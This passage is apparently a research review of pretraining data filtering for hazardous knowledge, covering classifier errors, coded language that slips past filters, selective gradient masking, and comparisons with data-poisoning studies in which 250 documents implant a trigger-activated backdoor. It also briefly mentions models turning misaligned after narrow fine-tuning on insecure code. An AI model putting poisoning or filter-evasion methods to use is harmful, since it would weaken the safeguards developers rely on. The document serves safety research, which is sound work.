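Zhang and colleagues prefer a version of the first reading. They think the phrases were common in pretraining but absent from the later stages, so the models partly lost the ability to use them. Their evidence is that a model given one polluted phrase tends to produce others. A model that had never trained on the phrases would not have learned to connect them. It could have learned the connection from pages like one they found in mC4, an ordinary news page with the name of a lottery game inserted 67 times at the top and bottom.

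Partial removal seems to fit the results best. OpenAI may have removed most of the spam but left enough for the model to learn some of the phrases and the links between them. The 43.7 per cent figure supports this only weakly, because the polluted tokens include phrases such as "watch online" that also appear on harmless pages. The removal also may not have been a safety measure, since developers routinely delete duplicate text, which would remove most copies of repeated spam. The tokens therefore can't be used to estimate the recall of OpenAI's filters, even for plain Chinese.

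OpenAI kept the vocabulary for years. Zhang and colleagues list o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 among the models that share it, and added GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss models to the list in August 2025. A new model can keep an old vocabulary and train on different text, so the later models may have trained on much cleaner Chinese text and still have several hundred inherited tokens they rarely use. We found no published analysis of the GPT-6 models' vocabulary.

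## What a model learns from the text that slips through

GPT-4o handles Chinese gambling phrases poorly, which suggests that a model can train on text that filtering missed and learn little from it. But outsiders don't know how much of that text was in GPT-4o's training data. Experiments in which researchers choose how much unwanted text to leave in a corpus give better evidence.

### Filtering with deliberately bad labels

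To test how much mislabelled tokens matter, Rathi and Radford took their best medical classifier, which already had an error rate of 11 per cent, and reversed a random share of its decisions. Some medical tokens therefore stayed in the training data and some harmless ones dropped out. If *a* is the classifier's accuracy and *r* is the share of decisions they reversed, then:

error rate = 1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*)

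The two subtracted terms are the decisions that end up correct, either because the classifier was right and its decision stood, or because it was wrong and its decision happened to be reversed. If the classifier's accuracy is 0.89, reversing a tenth of its decisions raises the error rate from 11 to about 19 per cent.

They trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each level of error. The first few extra errors did the most damage, and later ones did less and less. A developer with a fairly good filter may therefore still gain a lot by improving it.

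A developer who can't improve the classifier can use a stricter threshold and train a larger model. A very strict filter removes nearly all the medical text and much of the harmless text. A large enough model can still learn what it needs from the harmless text that remains, but it has almost no medical text to learn from. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, stricter thresholds gave a better balance between losing medical ability and keeping other abilities, provided the model was large enough. However, they varied the threshold of their best classifier, so it is an inference that this would work with a poor one.

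The stricter filters also made the models worse at everything else. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests that this loss may be greater for developers who have plenty of computing power but not enough text. Under those conditions, models benefited even from documents whose words were in random order. If even scrambled text helps, discarding large amounts of good text hurts performance considerably. The remedy also depends on large models, which need the most text.

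### Random mistakes and coded text

Coded language concentrates a filter's errors in one kind of document, while random errors spread evenly over a subject. Suppose a hazardous subject has ten topics of equal size and a filter misses 10 per cent of the text. If it misses text at random, 10 per cent of each topic remains. If people write about one topic entirely in code, the filter may leave all of that topic and remove the other nine completely. Recall is 90 per cent in both cases, but in the second the model may learn the coded topic almost as well as it would have without a filter. A test score averaged over all ten topics could easily hide this, just as the average in the protein study hid the result for influenza.

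Reversing decisions at random also tends to leave isolated medical words, while a coded post survives whole, so the experiment may understate how much a model can learn from coded text. But those isolated words are in the same plain vocabulary as the medical papers that Rathi and Radford used as a test, and a coded post may contain none of it, so the experiment could also overstate how much a model can learn. It is unclear which difference matters more.

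A stricter threshold won't catch a coded post that the classifier gives the same score as a harmless recipe. Better training labels might, and Rathi and Radford ran an experiment fairly close to this problem. They had a weak classifier label text, then trained a stronger classifier on those labels. The stronger classifier was better than the weak one at judging single tokens, so it must have corrected some of the weak one's mistakes, but it was worse at judging whole documents.

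Ordinary medical words appear many times, and a weak classifier labels them correctly at least some of the time, so a stronger classifier has some correct examples to learn from. If the weak classifier labels a code word harmless every time, the stronger one has no correct examples and would have to recognise the code from the surrounding words. This experiment did not test whether it can.

A classifier can also repeat its filtering mistakes in the evaluation. Glarou and Jaggi point out that they used the same classifier to filter their corpus and to sort some of their test documents into medical and general ones. They also tested on outside collections, which reduces the problem. Their suppression steps use only documents that the classifier found, so they don't cover the ones it missed.

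### Learning the subject in a removable part of the model

Selective gradient masking, the method that Shilov and colleagues use to confine an unwanted subject to a removable part of the model, is named for the gradients, the adjustments that training calculates for each weight. In their main experiment, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer, which pass information between words, and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units, which process it. Training then works as follows:

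1. A classifier sorts the corpus into text that clearly belongs to the unwanted subject, text that is clearly harmless, and unlabelled text.
2. On unwanted text, the model makes predictions with all its weights, but the training procedure sets the gradients of the ordinary weights to zero. Only the reserved weights change.
3. On harmless text, the procedure switches the reserved weights off, so the ordinary weights learn to work without them.
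4. On unlabelled text, training proceeds normally and can change any weight.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The team applied this to its English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. The unlabelled group contained the Spanish text that an imaginary classifier had missed and three-quarters of the English text.

In one run, the classifier missed a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After the team deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at predicting Spanish as an ordinary model that had trained on the English stories and about 965,000 Spanish tokens. Shilov and colleagues call the ratio of these numbers leakage:

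965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

With filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model trains normally on the text the classifier misses. With the alternative method, leakage in the largest model (64 million parameters) stayed at or below 0.02 even when the classifier missed 40 per cent of the Spanish. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

The figure of 965,000 may be too low. Deleting weights can make a model assign very low probabilities to Spanish words even if it still has some knowledge of the language. The team corrected for this in its main comparison but not when it measured leakage.

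### Why unlabelled text ends up there

The labelled Spanish text makes the reserved weights useful for predicting Spanish. When the model is later trained on an unlabelled Spanish story, it relies on those weights, so much of the adjustment goes to them. This makes them still more useful for Spanish, so the process reinforces itself.

To check this explanation, Shilov and colleagues gave a trained model new stories without labels and measured how strongly each story would change each group of weights. Spanish stories would change the reserved weights much more than English stories would. But English stories would change the ordinary weights only slightly more than Spanish ones. The researchers suspect that the direction of a change matters as well as its size, but they did not measure direction.

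They also tried the more realistic task of removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own topic classifier supplied the labels. For comparison, a weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

The table expresses each result in terms of compute. A figure of 95 per cent means an ordinary model could do equally well with 95 per cent less compute, and a negative figure means the method did better than ordinary training.

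| Method | Biology (%) | Related sciences (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than the strict filter and did much less damage to knowledge of related sciences. The filters did better on general knowledge because the team replaced the removed articles with more general ones.

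Masking's main advantage is that it tolerates missed text. It did not make the model much harder to retrain than filtering did. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology to restore the model's performance after either masking or strict filtering, and 85 million after weak filtering.

### Would coded text go to the same place?

Spanish is an easy case because many of its tokens never occur in the English stories, so a single word can identify it. Most biology articles also have a distinctive vocabulary. A post that discusses drugs in ordinary words doesn't, so where in the model the learning happens probably depends on whether the model has detected the post's topic.

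If the model takes "pot" in a sentence to mean marijuana, it should draw on the weights reserved for drugs, and most of what it learns from the sentence should go into them. Otherwise, the ordinary weights will learn from the sentence. The model might then know how people use "pot" in such sentences without connecting this to anything it knows about marijuana, and it would still know how they use the word after the reserved weights were deleted.

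Coded text could also end up in the harmless group. Shilov and colleagues kept that group entirely English and put every missed Spanish story in the unlabelled group, but a real classifier might confidently label a coded post harmless. The procedure would then switch off the reserved weights and make the ordinary weights learn the post, the opposite of what the developer wants. A developer could reduce this risk by filling the harmless group only with text from carefully checked sources. The group can be fairly small, since in the Wikipedia experiment it contained a tenth of the non-biology text.

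All of this is inference from experiments on languages and encyclopedia articles. The models were also very small, so leakage may be higher in commercial ones.

### Does the problem grow with the model?

Rathi and Radford measured the slowdown as a ratio between filtered and unfiltered models. This ratio grew with model size, but the filtered models still improved at medicine as they grew, just more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

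A rough calculation shows why this matters. By the rule of six operations per parameter for each token, their largest model took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations to train. Suppose a developer trains a much larger model with 10²⁶ operations and gets the same 7,000-fold slowdown. On medical text, the filtered model would match an unfiltered one trained with:

10²⁶ ÷ 7,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10²² operations

That is more than 30 times the compute used to train the largest unfiltered model in the study. The new model would learn far less medicine than an unfiltered model of its own size, but more than any model that Rathi and Radford trained. The slowdown would have to keep growing with compute for the new model to learn as little medicine as their filtered models did.

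Research on data poisoning gives another reason for concern. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents that began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. If the attack worked, the model produced gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger and behaved normally otherwise.

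The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training tokens, but the attack still worked on them. In a separate experiment, the team taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

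Shilov and colleagues take this to mean that larger models need more accurate classifiers. Suppose that 41,000 of the 410 million documents in a corpus are hazardous. A filter with 98 per cent recall would leave 820 of them. If 250 documents were enough to teach the hazard, the developer would need 99.4 per cent recall. For a corpus ten times larger with the same share of hazardous text, the developer would need 99.94 per cent.

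### Why poisoning is an imperfect comparison

An attacker writes poisoned documents to teach a model one thing, so every document repeats the same trigger and the same effect. The text that a filter misses is much more varied. Among 250 missed posts about drugs, perhaps three explain how to make one, and they may describe different methods.

The poisoned models also learned very simple behaviour. Producing gibberish requires no knowledge, and the model that switched to German could already write some German. Souly and colleagues did not determine whether more complex behaviour would take more documents. They found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch.

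The comparison is closer for code words, because learning that a certain word refers to a drug is a bit like learning that a certain string should lead to gibberish. In both cases the model has to link a signal to something simple. A model might therefore learn a new code word from a few hundred consistent uses. It would probably need more for an ordinary word such as "pot", because it also learns a different meaning from thousands of recipes.

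Factual knowledge seems to behave differently. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birthplace. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the data, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Recall began to rise once the share passed roughly 30 per cent.

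Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and reduces its overall error most by storing what is most useful for prediction. It stores rare facts only if they come up often enough or it has capacity to spare, so it learns almost none of them when they make up less than a critical share of the training data.

This favors filtering, because the hazardous text a filter misses could fall below the critical share. But the critical share gets smaller as models grow, and Gu and colleagues warn that small models may reveal little about what larger ones will learn from the same data. Most filtering experiments use small models, and a small model's failure to learn from missed text is weak evidence that a commercial model would also fail.

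The exact shares don't transfer to hazardous text, since the researchers used hundreds of thousands of unrelated biographies. When they removed some biographies at random, the models remembered more, because each remaining biography appeared more often. By the same reasoning, a model might learn a short, constantly reposted recipe more easily than a technical field scattered over thousands of pages.

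*Hubble* (2025) also finds that a passage's share of the corpus affects how well a model memorises it. Its models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with passages inserted in controlled amounts. The models memorised a password less well when the same number of copies appeared in a larger corpus, and they could forget sensitive text that did not appear again later in training.

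This seems to conflict with the poisoning result. The difference may be that a simple response to a trigger is easier to learn than an arbitrary string. If so, dilution would do more to keep a model from learning the exact quantities in a rare recipe than from learning a code word. Model size seems a less likely explanation. Souly and colleagues usually increased it along with the corpus, so larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples may have offset the dilution. But the attack still worked about equally well when they gave some models of the same size half or double the usual amount of text.

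### Inferring what nobody wrote down

A model could also learn a missing fact by combining hints from many documents, none of which contains it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) designed experiments to ask whether a model could still infer a dangerous fact from indirect evidence if a developer removed every statement of it from the training data.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on statements about the distance and direction between known cities and five hidden cities, which had code names like "City 50337" for Paris. The known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances contained small random errors, so no single statement revealed a hidden city's identity. The training data included 5,045 examples for each hidden city.

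The team then asked the model which city each name stood for, without repeating any of the distances or letting it reason in writing. It answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred, for example by choosing a food that people commonly eat in the hidden city over foods from neighbouring countries.

When the team instead put up to 200 of the examples in a prompt, GPT-3.5 failed the task. This supports the idea that a model in training can combine clues that a classifier reading one page at a time would miss. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the prompt held far fewer examples than the training data and the model again had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

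The ability was unreliable. In a task with hidden mathematical functions, the model could write down most of the simple ones but had trouble with more complicated formulas. It did poorly, though better than chance, when the examples didn't name the hidden rule. A name such as "City 50337" may help the model link evidence from different examples. If that is right, a new spelling would be easier to decode than a common word with a second meaning, because the new spelling has no other use.

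Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences about real hazards, which would require much more complex reasoning. The training data in their experiments was also much more concentrated than a web corpus, where a few useful hints may be spread among billions of irrelevant pages. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and models have improved a great deal since.

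*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews studies in which models trained on insecure computer code could report that their code was insecure. Narrow training on bad examples, such as risky financial advice, also made models misbehave on unrelated subjects. If a filter misses text that expresses a harmful attitude, that text might therefore affect a model's behaviour on other subjects too. But the effect could be much weaker in pretraining, because the corpus would contain only traces of such text, while the fine-tuning sets were full of bad examples.

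### Glossaries

A model doesn't have to infer what a code means if another page explains it. Journalists explained the "dance party" vocabulary of anti-vaccine groups, and researchers published a glossary of dog whistles. Such pages are harmless and often useful, so a filter that works as intended should keep them. A model trained on them could interpret coded posts that the filter missed.

No known experiment covers public glossaries and pretraining. In the closest substitute, *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots. One, Pangolin, always answered in German. Another gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and the third used words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them.

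The researchers then showed the model sample answers and asked for the chatbot's name. GPT-4o clearly succeeded only for Pangolin. After it saw answers full of words beginning with vowels, it became less likely to give the right name. Evidently, a model won't always recognise something described in its training data.

But when the team trained GPT-4o on answers with more and more words beginning with vowels, a version that had already learned the descriptions picked up the habit more strongly than one that hadn't. Glossaries might similarly help a model learn more from each coded post, although learning a word's meaning differs from learning a chatbot's habit.

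A keyword filter may remove some glossaries by accident. A page that explains slang terms for drugs has to name the drugs in plain words, so a blocklist of drug names would catch it but miss posts written in that slang. Removing glossaries on purpose would be difficult, because dictionaries and news articles explain codes too. It would also make the model less useful to moderators, and it wouldn't stop anyone from pasting a glossary into a prompt.

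### Knowing the word and knowing the method

A model can learn what a code word refers to without learning how to do anything dangerous. Learning that "pot" means marijuana, for example, doesn't teach it how to grow the plant.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this distinction inside a model that had learned hidden cities and functions. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters. In many cases, the training did little more than add a fixed vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal activations, which pushed the model towards a concept it already had. For the city task, adding a vector only where the invented name appeared was enough for the model to answer questions about the real city.

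The model had already learned a lot about the real city, so it only had to connect the new name to that city. If a filter had removed nearly everything about the city from pretraining, the model would have gained very little from the connection. Decoding should therefore be most dangerous when the model has already learned the hazardous material elsewhere. This is an inference, and the explanation may not cover every case, since one of Wang and colleagues' tasks did not produce the expected generalisation.

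The text that a filter misses could itself teach a model the hazard. Suppose someone writes a recipe in plain language and disguises only the product's name. The model can learn the steps without decoding anything, and once it connects the code word to the product, it can answer a plain question about how to make the product. Documents like this should be the main concern for anyone using a filter that looks mainly for the product's name.

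A recipe in which the ingredients and steps are also in code would be much harder to use. If a model decodes each term with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of decoding all *n* terms is *p*ⁿ. At the 56 per cent success rate from the city experiment, it would decode all five terms of a five-term recipe only about 6 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per term, it would decode all ten terms of a ten-term recipe about 35 per cent of the time. In a real recipe, decoding one term helps with the next, so a strong model could do considerably better. It could also fill some gaps using ordinary knowledge of chemistry.

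Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier removes text about medicine, while the aim is to remove whatever makes a model better at medicine, and some of that text may not look medical. For example, a harmless laboratory manual may teach much of the skill needed to make a drug. Removing every coded post would leave that manual in the training data, even though a coded post about buying the drug can teach almost nothing.

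The distinction also gives developers a reason to test a filtered model in slang as well as in plain language. A model that never connected the slang to the drug's ordinary name might fail a question that uses the ordinary name but still answer the same question in slang.
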